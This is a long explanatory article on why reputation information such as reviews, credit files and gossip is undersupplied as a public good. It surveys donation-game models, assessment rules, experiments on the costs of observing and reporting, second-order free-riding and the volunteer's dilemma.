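# Free-riding on reputation information: why too little is gathered and shared, and what sustains the supply

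## What is reputation information, and why is it a public good?

Reputation information is any record or report of how someone behaved towards others that people use to decide how to treat that person. Examples include star ratings, credit files and gossip. People depend on it when they deal with strangers, with whom they have no history. But somebody has to watch, judge and report the behaviour first, which takes time and effort, and most of the benefit goes to other people. This creates a free-rider problem, because each person does best by using what others supply and supplying nothing.

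Suppose a woman buys a used camera on an auction site and the seller knowingly sends her a broken one. She could write a report in two minutes, but she will avoid this seller whether or not she writes it. The report can help only later buyers, whom she will probably never meet.

Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, followed 1,000 eBay sellers over five months of 1999 and found that 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once. A villager who has a bad experience spends a few minutes telling each friend, whereas an online buyer can report one in under a minute and reach millions. Resnick and Zeckhauser still saw little incentive for buyers to write reports, noting that "even keystrokes are costly."

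### The donation game and its rules of judgement

Theorists usually study cooperation among strangers with the donation game, in which two players drawn at random from a population become donor and recipient. The donor can give up an amount *c* so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*, or can refuse. The recipient has no way to return the favor, and the two may never meet again, so refusing always saves the donor *c*. But if everyone refuses, no one gains anything, whereas if everyone helps, each person gains *b* − *c* for every two turns, one as donor and one as recipient.

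One solution is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. A discriminator is a player who helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. Real people behave somewhat like discriminators. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes an experiment he ran with Claus Wedekind on eight groups of ten Swiss students. Each donor could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4, and could see that student's earlier choices under a pseudonym. The experimenters had ruled out direct repayment. In seven of the eight groups, the students who received money had more generous records on average than those who did not.

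A discriminator needs an assessment rule to turn an observed action into a good or bad reputation. Three rules dominate the literature. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) compares them under the names SCORING, MILD and STERN. The table shows the reputation each rule gives a donor.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
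|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring (SCORING) | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing (MILD) | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging (STERN) | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The three scoring rules differ only in how they judge people's treatment of bad recipients. Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a cheat damages her own reputation, so the next discriminator she meets may refuse to help her. Simple standing and stern judging both remove that penalty, and stern judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a cheat.

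The rules also require different amounts of information. Under image scoring, an observer only has to see whether the donor helped. Under simple standing, the observer must also know whether the recipient deserved help, which depends on how that recipient treated someone earlier, and whether that person deserved help, and so on. Milinski argues that one gap in this history can leave an observer unable to judge, while someone with an image score of +15 stays positive even if a few acts go unrecorded. He and his colleagues tested the two rules by planting a player who always refused to help. Other participants penalised people who had refused this player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than simple standing predicts. People may use image scoring because they have too little information to apply standing, but this is Milinski's conjecture, which the experiment did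 not test.

Most donation-game models take the supply of reputation information as given. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), a fixed rule updates every agent's reputation after each game. Each agent sees its opponent's reputation with probability *q* and treats an unknown opponent as good. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), each recipient sends a signal about the donor, and sending it doesn't reduce the recipient's payoff. These are reasonable simplifications for studying how agents learn to use reputations, but they leave out the work of producing reputation information. In *Reputation Failure* (2019), the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel similarly objects that even leading economic models have buyers and sellers trade while reliable information about them "miraculously emerges".

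### Who can use a reputation record

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep non-payers out at reasonable cost. Dionisio and Gordo (2006), in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma*, give an example of each combination. A toothbrush is rival and excludable. Cable television is excludable but non-rival, since one more viewer takes nothing from the rest. Fish in the sea are rival but non-excludable, since it is hard to keep people from catching them. National defence is neither rival nor excludable, which makes it a public good.

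A reputation record is non-rival, since a thousand buyers can read the report on the camera seller without using it up. Whether it is excludable is less clear. Gossip is hard to contain, and eBay showed feedback profiles to everyone by default. But whoever keeps a record can sometimes restrict access to it. Zagat, the restaurant guide, sold its ratings as a book, though it offered almost all of the same information free on the web, and credit companies charge for what they know about borrowers. Arbel treats reputation as always non-excludable, which seems right for gossip and open reviews but too strong for a credit file. A record with restricted access is non-rival but excludable, like cable television.

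Even so, buyers who never paid for access get part of the benefit, because a seller who cannot tell which buyers have read his file has reason to treat them all honestly. *How effective are electronic reputation mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) reports a similar result from a laboratory market. Feedback made trade substantially more efficient, but the benefits of honest dealing went to the whole community. When the same partners met repeatedly, more of those benefits stayed with the people who had behaved well.

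Suppose a report costs a buyer 1 to write, and 20 later buyers would each save 0.5 by reading it. The report is worth 20 × 0.5 = 10 to the group, or 9 after subtracting her cost. But it is worth nothing to her, so she ends up at −1 if she writes it and at 0 if she does not.

Now suppose 21 buyers each face this choice about a different seller, and every report is useful to the other 20 buyers. If they all write, each pays 1 and saves 10, for a net gain of 9. A buyer who stays silent while the other 20 write gains 10. If nobody writes, nobody gains anything. Each buyer is therefore better off by 1 staying silent, whatever the others do, but if all stay silent, each is 9 worse off than if all had written. Gazzale (2005), in *Giving Gossips Their Due*, likewise concludes that buyers who pay the cost of reporting contribute to a public good, and that the beneficiaries are probably strangers.

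The example treats every report as equally useful, but in practice the first warning about a dishonest seller is worth far more than the fiftieth. With 20 readers and a cost of 1, a report is worth writing only if it saves each reader more than 0.05 on average. Nakamura and Dieckmann quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that because information is so easy to copy, only some members of a society need to acquire it. In the best outcome, therefore, only some buyers report. This makes free-riding harder to spot, since a silent buyer may be shirking or may have nothing useful to add.

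If reputation information is a public good, there will be too few reports relative to their value, but a few people with unusual motives can still supply many. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that eBay buyers left unpaid feedback on more than half of their transactions. They suspected that many wrote from a kind of civic duty, and others from courtesy or in hope of a good rating in return. Such motives also affect what people report. Arbel argues that people are more inclined to share very good or very bad experiences, so volunteers' reports will tend to miss the middling ones.

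### Gathering information and sharing it

The camera buyer gathered her information by accident, when the seller cheated her, so she faces only a reporting cost, which is what a person gives up to pass information on. In other settings, most of the cost is an acquisition cost, which is what a person gives up to observe, look up, remember or judge someone's behaviour.

People learn about each other from personal encounters, from watching as bystanders, and from gossip. *Reciprocity and Reputation* (Russell, 2016) compares using other people's experience to what biologists call producing and scrounging, where one animal takes the risk of finding food and another steals it. Someone who sees a man injure a friend learns to avoid the man without getting hurt. The friend produced that information unintentionally, by being injured. Unlike an animal whose food is stolen, the friend still has his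 knowledge after someone else uses it.

Gathering and sharing can each fail without the other. Sometimes nobody observes the behavior, which becomes more likely as societies grow larger and more anonymous, according to *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025). In other cases, people have the information but don't share it. If 20 buyers have each met a different dishonest seller and none of them reports it, the 21st buyer learns nothing from their experience. Paying for reports might well get those 20 buyers to share what they know, but it would help much less where nobody had observed anything, and it might just reward guessing.

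Looking someone up is also a way of gathering reputation information, and people have a stronger private reason to do it in markets than in the donation game. A buyer who checks a seller's file protects her own money. The recipient cannot harm a donor, so checking tells the donor only whether to spend *c*, and perhaps how others will judge him for it. Much of the value of his checking comes from the pressure it puts on people who refuse to help, which benefits everyone who might later meet them.

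### Why some researchers call this a "tragedy of the commons"

Nakamura and Dieckmann write that the availability and reliability of reputation information "suffers from a tragedy of the commons". The phrase comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 described a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps the whole gain from selling it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. If there are 20 herdsmen, he bears about a twentieth of the harm he causes. So each herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

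Strictly speaking, a tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a rival resource. Reading reputation records doesn't use them up, but too few people may write them. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, complain that Hardin's phrase has become a catchphrase for free-rider problems of every kind. They also point out that ideas, which people can use without depleting them, have roughly the opposite problem to Hardin's, underproduction. Nakamura and Dieckmann use the phrase in this looser sense, for a shared good in short supply. So does Milinski, who applies it to laboratory games about contributing to a common fund.

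Loosely calling reputation information a commons does little harm as long as nobody concludes that its use should be limited. Limiting grazing can save a pasture, but an extra reader doesn't use up a report. Turning readers away therefore only destroys value, unless the restriction raises money for the people who supply the reports or persuades more people to write them.

### Second-order free-riders

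The laboratory games that Milinski describes also show how a remedy for free-riding can create a free-rider problem of its own. Four players each decide whether to put €1 into a common account, and the experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among them. A contributor gets back only €0.50 of her own euro, so contributions usually start high and then decline. They stay high if players can punish each other, for instance by paying €1 to take €3 from someone who gave nothing. But a player who always contributes and leaves the punishing to others benefits just as much from the high contributions, without paying the €1 to punish.

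She is a second-order free-rider, someone who cooperates but leaves others to maintain the system that keeps cooperation going. The idea grew out of work on collective action. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a shared interest will not automatically act on it. Social scientists before him had generally assumed that they would, according to *Models of Collective Action*. Groups may need selective incentives, meaning rewards for those who contribute or penalties for those who do not. Later researchers credit the sociologist Pamela Oliver with observing that providing these incentives is itself a collective problem. Her 1980 paper, *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, also found that rewards work well for motivating a small number of cooperators and punishments for securing unanimous cooperation. If Arrow is right that a society needs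 only some people to gather information, Oliver's finding modestly favours rewarding reporters.

The second-order problem is not always harder than the first-order one. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found cooperation in sanctioning surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the underlying task. Hypocrites, who shirk the task while pressing others to do it, may even help a group get started. People can also show disapproval of those who fail to enforce. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, presented hypothetical cases to the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal sanctions to sustain participation in warfare. The Turkana wanted to punish second-order free-riders as well.

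Under indirect reciprocity, a discriminator punishes a bad recipient by refusing to help. Refusing saves her *c*, so indirect reciprocity seems at first to avoid this problem. In 2004 Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd built a model on this idea, in which players withhold help from anyone who failed to contribute to a joint project. Fowler (2005) replied in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* that their model left the problem unsolved.

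Refusing to help is easy only for someone who already knows whom to refuse. In *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) explicitly link this problem to costly punishment. They compare a discriminator who contributes a cost *k* to the shared system of assessment with one who evades it. Both help and refuse the same recipients, and if others cannot tell them apart, both receive the same help, so the evader ends up ahead by exactly *k*. On an auction site, the evader is the honest buyer who pays promptly and reads the reviews before every purchase but never writes one. Sasaki and colleagues build on earlier theoretical work showing that natural selection disfavours indirect reciprocity unless such assessment costs are negligible.

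## What does it cost to find out about other people?

The table lists seven costs of gathering and sharing reputation information, and shows how each could arise from the sale of the broken camera. Observing, remembering, judging and looking up are acquisition costs. The other three fall on people who report.

| Cost | What a person gives up | In the camera sale |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Time spent watching, or the harm of being the victim | The buyer learns that the seller cheats by losing her money |
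| Remembering | Mental effort, or the trouble of keeping notes | She must recognise the seller's name when he lists another camera |
| Judging | The effort of working out whether someone had a good reason | She works out whether he knew the camera was broken |
| Looking up | Time or money spent on a record | The next buyer reads the seller's reviews |
| Reporting | Time and effort | She spends two minutes writing a review |
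| Helping a rival | An advantage over competitors | If she resells cameras, her warning also protects other dealers |
| Retaliation | Safety from revenge | The seller posts a bad review of her |

### Observing and remembering

*The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) simulates 400 players on a ring, each of whom acts once per period as a donor to a nearby player. In one version, a single observer judges each donor and everyone adopts that verdict, which takes 400 observations per period. In another, all 399 other players watch and judge for themselves, which takes 159,600. The simulation ignores the effort of observing, but a real community would save a great deal of it by sharing one person's observations. Each member would then prefer that somebody else did the observing.

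An observer must also remember what she saw. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some students played without a break, and others had to play the card game Memory between rounds.

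Most of the uninterrupted students used versions of a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move that has just scored well and otherwise switches. The rest used generous tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move but sometimes forgives a defection. Generous tit-for-tat requires less memory, and more students used it when they also had to play Memory. Students who kept to Pavlov did better in the cooperation game but worse at Memory, because recalling more of the cooperation game made them forget more cards. They only had to keep track of their current partner, whereas a discriminator may have to remember dozens of people.

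*The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) reports that having to update the contents of memory impaired people's use of strategies, but having to hold something in memory did not. This matters for reputations, which change whenever someone acts. Experiments with other distracting tasks conflict. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016) reports no effect on the mental processes behind cooperation. But in the same researchers' *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021), people who had to classify tones while playing cooperated less and punished defectors less. Memory limits which strategies people use, but its effect on how much they cooperate is less certain.

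### Judging

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, sort assessment rules by what an observer must know. A first-order rule, such as image scoring, uses only the donor's action. Second-order rules, such as simple standing and stern judging, add the recipient's reputation. Third-order rules add the donor's own current reputation, and fourth-order rules add the recipient's previous reputation. A second-order judge can use the recipient's current reputation without knowing the history behind it, but only if somebody does the work of keeping every reputation up to date.

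Santos and his co-authors measure a rule's complexity, κ, by writing the shortest logical statement of when a donor becomes good and counting the conditions in it. Image scoring has one condition, that the donor helped, so κ = 1. Under simple standing, a donor is good if he helped or if the recipient was bad, so κ = 2. Under stern judging, a donor is good if he helped and the recipient was good, or if he refused and the recipient was bad, so κ = 4. The most complex rule they consider has κ = 32.

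They then simulated evolution in populations of 50 under all 65,536 rules up to fourth order, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Stern judging kept cooperation above 90%, and more complex rules did no better. Simple standing, which does well when players have only simpler strategies to choose from, no longer sustained high cooperation. Stern judging kept its advantage when complicated strategies carried a cost, but that cost applied only to donors deciding whether to help, not to the bystander who judges them. The model therefore shows that simple rules can be enough, but not that people would make the effort to apply them.

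κ is also a poor guide to acquisition costs. Under simple standing, an observer who sees a donor help can stop there, because the donor is good whoever the recipient was. Under stern judging she must always find out about the recipient. If donors help nine times out of ten, simple standing requires the recipient's reputation in only a tenth of cases.

Stern judging also needs people to agree on each player's reputation, and Santos and colleagues assume that they do. In the ring simulations of Sasaki and colleagues, stern judging and simple standing could both reach full cooperation when players shared one observer's verdict. When players judged separately, each with a 1% chance of error, simple standing still worked under a broad range of conditions, but cooperation under stern judging fell to zero unless the benefit of help was high and each player had few neighbours. Under stern judging,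 an observer who wrongly thinks a recipient is bad will also condemn whoever helps him, so one mistake leads to further disagreements.

Milinski's experiment with a player who always refused suggested that people mostly ignore the recipient's reputation. Newer studies find that they do use it, mainly to judge refusals. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) had 604 Japanese participants rate imaginary donors from 0 to 100. Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. Among donors who helped, the recipient's reputation made a difference of only about 4 points. Tateishi and Imada suggest that their results may differ from Milinski's because their participants had all the facts in front of them, while his were playing the game themselves and had more to keep track of. They concede that they have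 no firm basis for this explanation. Their participants were also more willing to give money to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, despite rating the former lower, and Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this.

People may also use more than two grades of reputation. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, showed participants 18 scenarios with good, neutral and bad characters. Helping moved a donor up one level, to a maximum of good, and refusing moved him down one, except that refusing a bad recipient left his reputation unchanged. This is a third-order rule, since the result depends on the donor's previous reputation, but it is easy to apply. In simulations it could sustain nearly full cooperation. The participants were given every reputation,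 though, so the experiment shows how people judge when they have the information, but not whether they would look for it.

### Information that people ignore

Even free information takes attention. In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) had 152 students decide whether to give up 100 points so that a recipient gained 300. Ten facts about each recipient were available. Five showed whether he had helped in each of his last five rounds, and five showed how helpful the people he faced had been. After ten practice rounds with no limit, students could open up to four facts for free before each decision. They opened none in 14% of rounds and looked only at the recipient's own actions in another 25%.

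The students also looked up information and then did not act on it. If a student first learned that the recipient had faced a helpful person, the student's decision depended strongly on whether the recipient had helped that person. If the recipient had faced an unhelpful person, students still checked what the recipient did more than 60% of the time, but what they found made no significant difference to their decisions. Okada and colleagues call this selective inattention. The evidence is fairly weak, since this last result is based on 254 of 6,232 decisions and the students were dealing with simulated players. Still, the result suggests that counting how often people look at a record will overstate how much they use it.

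### Paying to look someone up

A small price can sharply reduce how often people seek information about others. In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), 160 people played in groups of ten. Donors could give up 200 points so that a recipient gained 250, and they always saw the recipient's last three choices. In 12 of the 16 groups, donors could also pick one of those choices and ask how helpful the person it affected had been. The request was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points, less than two euro cents, in the other six. The paper's totals imply that donors made a request in roughly half of their decisions when it was free and about one in nine when it was not.

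Donors who paid were choosier, with refusals accounting for 87.5% of paid requests and 62.5% of free ones. Donors also asked most often when the recipient had a mixed record, which is when an extra fact is most likely to change the decision. They helped 60% of the time when requests were free, 51% when requests were paid and 48% when they could not ask, though these differences were not statistically significant. Tateishi and Imada describe a similar experiment by Aljaž Ule and colleagues, in which the extra information also had a small price. Among people who helped selectively, about twice as many relied only on the recipient's own actions as also used the extra information.

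In an experiment reported in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers* (Duffy, Xie and Lee, 2011), investors could buy a trustee's whole history. An investor could keep 35 points or hand them to the trustee, in which case they became 100. The trustee then either kept all 100 or returned 45. Players were paired at random within groups of six. After each period there was an 80% chance of another, so a sequence lasted five periods on average. When investors knew nothing about the trustees, about a third of meetings ended with an investment and a return. When they saw full histories for free, about 78% did.

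In the last part of each session, a history cost 2 points. Investors bought one only 24.5% of the time, yet about 65% of meetings still ended with an investment and a return. That rate was significantly higher than with no information and not significantly lower than with free histories. However, a comparison of six sessions could easily miss a real drop.

In theory, investors should have bought more often. If all trustees were honest, nobody would pay to check them, but if nobody checked, trustees would cheat. The model therefore predicts that some investors check and some trustees cheat. Checking saves an investor 35 points whenever it exposes a cheat, so it is worth 2 points when 2/35 of trustees, or 5.7%, are cheats. An honest trustee earns 55 points in each of five periods, or 275 in total. A cheat earns 100 in the first period, when he has no history, and 100 from each later investor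 who does not check. If a share *p* of investors check and the rest always invest, he can expect 100 + 4 × 100 × (1 − *p*). This equals the honest trustee's 275 when *p* is about 56.3%, which is the predicted purchase rate.

At the actual rate of 24.5%, the same formula gives a trustee who cheats about 400 points. Cheating would have been profitable even allowing for uninformed investors who kept their money, yet trustees returned the 45 points in 88% of cases. They could not see whether an investor had checked, so they may have overestimated the risk. They may also have kept a habit from earlier in the session, when histories were free. In one session, investors bought histories 1.3% of the time and trustees returned money 98.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the mere availability of the information creates a large positive externality, a benefit to people who did not pay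 for it.

The model also implies that paid checking can never eliminate cheating, because investors stop checking once cheats are rare enough. The share of trustees who cheat settles at the price of a check divided by 35, so at a price of 7 points, one in five would cheat.

### How sellers exploit customers who read little

The length of the record matters too. Among groups that began the experiment with free information, 77% of meetings ended with an investment and a return when investors saw the trustee's full history, compared with 35% when they saw only his last move. A trustee who is judged on his last move can repair his reputation with one honest deal. The gap was smaller, and not statistically significant, among groups that had first played without information. But Santos and his co-authors cite a model of online trading in which publishing a seller's detailed feedback history produces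 no more cooperation than publishing his latest rating.

In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, Liu (2011) models a firm that meets a sequence of customers, each of whom chooses how much of its past record to buy. The firm may be good or opportunistic, and only the firm knows which. Because customers must pay for the record, they look back only so far. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last bad deal is too old for any of them to find. It then exploits the customers who trust it and starts rebuilding its reputation.

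Suppose no buyer reads more than three records. A seller cheats one buyer and then deals honestly with the next three. Even if the following buyer reads the three most recent records, he finds no cheating, so the seller can cheat him. An earlier version of *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* calls this cycle reputation renewal and proves that it appears in every equilibrium for a wide class of games and several ways of pricing information.

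Customers could slow the cycle by reading further back. If they all read four records, the seller would have to complete four honest deals between cheats. But each customer would pay the full cost of their own fourth record, while other customers would get much of the benefit of the seller's better behaviour.

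## Why can a very small cost end cooperation in the models?

In Duffy and colleagues' trust game, most trustees stayed honest even though few investors paid to check them. In some evolutionary models of the donation game, however, a reporting cost equal to 1% of the benefit of help ends cooperation completely. This result is easier to understand if we separate how much reputation information discriminators need from whether anyone has a reason to supply it.

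### How much information discriminators need

Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose discriminators also help recipients they know nothing about. A donor who helps a good recipient loses *c*. If he refuses, he keeps *c* but gets a bad reputation. The next time he needs help, the donor he meets will know this with probability *q* and refuse him, so he loses *qb* on average. Helping therefore leaves him better off only if *qb* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*b*.

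If help costs 1 and is worth 5, *q*, the share of reputations that donors know, must exceed 0.2. Refusing to help saves 1. It loses 2.5 when donors know half of all reputations, but only 0.5 when they know a tenth, and people who never help then do better than discriminators. If help is worth only 2, donors must know more than half of all reputations.

Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, found the same threshold by checking every combination of 8 rules for deciding whom to help and 64 rules for judging donors. The only helping rule that ever sustained full cooperation was to help good and unknown recipients and refuse bad ones.

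This threshold assumes that the observer knows the recipient's reputation whenever the donor does. An observer who doesn't know it can't tell whether a refusal was justified. If she condemns the donor anyway, she will sometimes punish a discriminator for rightly refusing a cheat, and people who help everyone may then do better than discriminators. If she gives the donor the benefit of the doubt, people who never help escape condemnation more often. Under this second rule, refusing a good recipient hurts the donor only if the observer knew that the recipient was good and a later donor knows that the observer condemned the refusal. Each has probability *q*, so the expected loss falls from *qb* to *q*²*b*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *q* must now exceed about 0.45.

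Each person contributes very little to *q*. Suppose 1,000 people each have the job of reporting a thousandth of what happens, and a donor whose last act went unreported counts as unknown. If one person stops reporting, *q* falls from 1 to 0.999. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, cooperation could survive until only 200 people were still reporting. Each person who stops saves the reporting cost and loses almost nothing. Even the person who brings *q* down to 0.2 by not reporting ends up no worse off than anyone else, and natural selection favours whoever does better than the rest.

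### What happens when nobody reports an act

In some models, a donor keeps his old reputation when nobody reports what he did. Observers then report a refusal only with probability *q*, but a bad reputation lasts longer, because the donor can only regain a good one when someone reports a good deed. If observers report one act in ten, he has to wait ten rounds on average. His expected loss from refusing is therefore *q* × (1/*q*) × *b* = *b*. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Heejeong Kim and Yohsuke Murase prove that the two effects cancel exactly, so cooperation requires only *b* > *c* however rarely people observe each other. They contrast this with reputation fading, where a reputation is sometimes unknown and cooperation again requires *q* > *c*/*b*.

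So rare observation does much less harm if people remember old verdicts. But the result requires people to stay for a long time. Someone who will leave after three rounds can't lose ten rounds of help, and if he already has a bad reputation, he may see no point in repairing it. The result also requires everyone to hold the same opinion of each person. Kim and Murase point out that when people judge separately, rarer observation makes their opinions diverge, and cooperation becomes unstable.

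More observation can even reduce cooperation if it is unevenly spread. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models people who sometimes act in public, where they are always seen, and sometimes in private, where they may not be. Suppose half of all encounters are public and observers see a tenth of the private ones, so that 55% of encounters are seen overall. Someone caught refusing to help in private can then repair his reputation in 1/0.55 = 1.8 rounds on average. His expected loss from a private refusal is 0.1 × 1.8 × *b*, or about 0.18*b*, so helping in private pays only if *b* is more than 5.5 times *c*. If all encounters were private, with the same one-in-ten chance of being seen, *b* would only have to exceed *c*, because without public encounters he would need ten rounds on average to repair his reputation.

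Punishment can reduce the information that cooperation requires. Kim and Murase let donors give up α to take β from a bad recipient, instead of merely refusing to help. With fading reputations, the condition becomes *q*(*b* + β) > *c*, provided that *q*(*b* + β) also exceeds α. Suppose *c* = 1, *b* = 2, α = 0.5 and β = 4. Someone whose bad reputation comes to light now loses 6 instead of 2, so the minimum *q* falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Donors would seldom have to punish, because nearly everyone would cooperate. But punishment cannot work if *q* is zero, and nobody in these models has a reason to keep it above zero.

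### Why reporting never pays

Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, let observers choose whether to report. In their model, players from an infinite population meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to help the other. An observer watches each player and can pay a reporting cost *r* to update that player's reputation for everyone. If she doesn't, the old reputation remains. Keeping old reputations makes this kind of model more favorable to cooperation, but cooperation still collapses.

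The proof takes three steps. Suppose a woman reports with probability *x* whenever she is an observer.

1. Her average payoff per round is what she earns from giving and receiving help, minus *rx*.
2. What she earns from giving and receiving help depends on whom she helps and on her own reputation. Her reputation depends on how she treats others and on whether other observers report it. Her own *x* has no effect on either.
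3. So *x* enters her payoff only through the cost *rx*, and her payoff is highest when *x* = 0.

Suppose everyone helps, with *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.01. Someone who always reports earns 5 − 1 − 0.01 = 3.99 per round, and someone who never reports earns 4. Non-reporters therefore leave slightly more offspring and become more common. As reports disappear, reputations stop changing. Everyone in the model starts with a good reputation, so discriminators then help everyone, including people who never help. Those people save *c* each round and take over.

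The argument works for any positive *r*, because a smaller cost only makes reporters die out more slowly. It also works for any ratio of *b* to *c*, and for any assessment rule that uses the donor's action and the reputations of both players, which covers image scoring, simple standing and stern judging. A better rule can't help, because rules determine how a report affects the person it is about, not what the reporter gets for making it. Suzuki and Kimura show that the result also holds when people consider their own reputation when deciding whether to help.

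### Simulations, and observers of observers

Suzuki and Kimura then simulated a finite population of 200, with reputation scores from −5 to +5. Each round had a random donor, recipient and observer. A donor tried to help if the recipient's score was above the donor's threshold, but 5% of attempts failed. Help was worth 1, and its cost varied between runs. Individuals inherited their threshold and whether they reported, with occasional mutations, and those who earned more were more likely to have offspring.

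When reporting was free, cooperation evolved more easily the lower the cost of helping and the more rounds each individual played. When reporting cost either 0.1 or 0.01, cooperation disappeared under all three assessment rules. These results are from the 1,000th generation, averaged over 200 runs. Suzuki and Kimura don't report results for costs below 0.01. In a population of 200, a much smaller disadvantage might be hard to distinguish from luck, so the claim that any cost at all ends cooperation depends on the proof for infinite populations.

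Cooperation still failed when the report was left to the recipient, who is in the same position as the buyer of the broken camera.

One possible fix is to give a bad reputation to people who don't report. Suzuki and Kimura added a second-order observer, who watches the first observer and can, at a cost, raise her score by one if she reported or lower it by one if she did not. This sustained cooperation only when second-order observation was free. Otherwise, second-order observers had the same reason to stay silent as the first observers had before, because their own reputations did not depend on whether they adjusted the score. A third layer of observers with costs of their own would presumably fail for the same reason, although Sasaki and colleagues later argued that indirect reciprocity can overcome this free-rider problem.

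The proof is hard to fault given its assumptions, but it depends heavily on the second step, in which reporting has no effect on how others treat the reporter. If a donor can guess whether the person watching him will report, he has more reason to behave well in front of someone he expects to report. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018), in *Social Norms of Cooperation With Costly Reputation Building*, modelled people who could anticipate reports and found two assessment rules that sustained cooperation despite a reporting cost. How well the rules worked was sensitive to the size of the cost and to how accurately people guessed.

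Suzuki and Kimura suggest other ways cooperation might survive the cost of reporting. If a population consists of many separate groups, groups with more reporters could cooperate more and outcompete the rest. If people interact only with neighbours, reporters might form clusters and benefit mainly each other. In a small enough community, people can see for themselves how others behave and may not need reports. In the first two cases, the benefits of reporting go disproportionately to other reporters, which can't happen in a population that mixes at random. Suzuki and Kimura left both cases for later work, so their paper doesn't show how large a reporting cost would end cooperation in such populations.

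### When the observer also benefits

Sometimes the people who gather information can use it themselves. Suppose several shopkeepers are deciding whether to give a newcomer credit. Any one of them could spend an hour asking about him in his last town, and all would benefit from the answer. Each would rather someone else went, but would go himself if he were sure nobody else would.

This is a volunteer's dilemma, a game Diekmann introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of *N* people gains *v* if at least one of them acts, and everyone who acts loses *k*, which is less than *v*. Acting is therefore better when no one else acts, whereas in Suzuki and Kimura's model doing nothing is always best. There are *N* stable outcomes in which only one person acts, but Diekmann (1993) notes that people usually can't reach one without coordinating.

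If they cannot coordinate and all behave alike, each will act with some probability. Let *s* be the chance that any one person does nothing. Someone who acts gets *v* − *k* for certain. Someone who does nothing gets *v* unless the other *N* − 1 people all do nothing too, so he expects *v*(1 − *s*^(*N*−1)). People will only randomise if the two options are equally good, which requires

*s*^(*N*−1) = *k*/*v*, or *s* = (*k*/*v*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

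The probability that nobody acts is *s*^*N*, or (*k*/*v*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). The table shows what happens when acting costs a tenth of what each person gains from the information.

| Number of people | Chance that a given person does nothing | Chance that nobody acts | Average number who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 98% | 9.8% | 2.3 |

Larger groups are more likely to end up with no information, because each person relies more on the others. They also waste effort, since on average more than two people gather information that one could have gathered for everyone. But the chance that nobody gathers it stays below *k*/*v*, however large the group. If the cost is 1% of the benefit to each person, that chance is less than 1%. A small cost therefore does little harm in this model, whereas in Suzuki and Kimura's model it does as much harm as a large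 one.

*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups are still more likely to fail when only one volunteer has to do the work. But experiments do not confirm this prediction, and *Let George Do It* observes that many large groups have overcome their free-rider problems. Some of them may have coordinated, for example by taking turns, which would avoid both the risk that nobody acts and duplicated effort.

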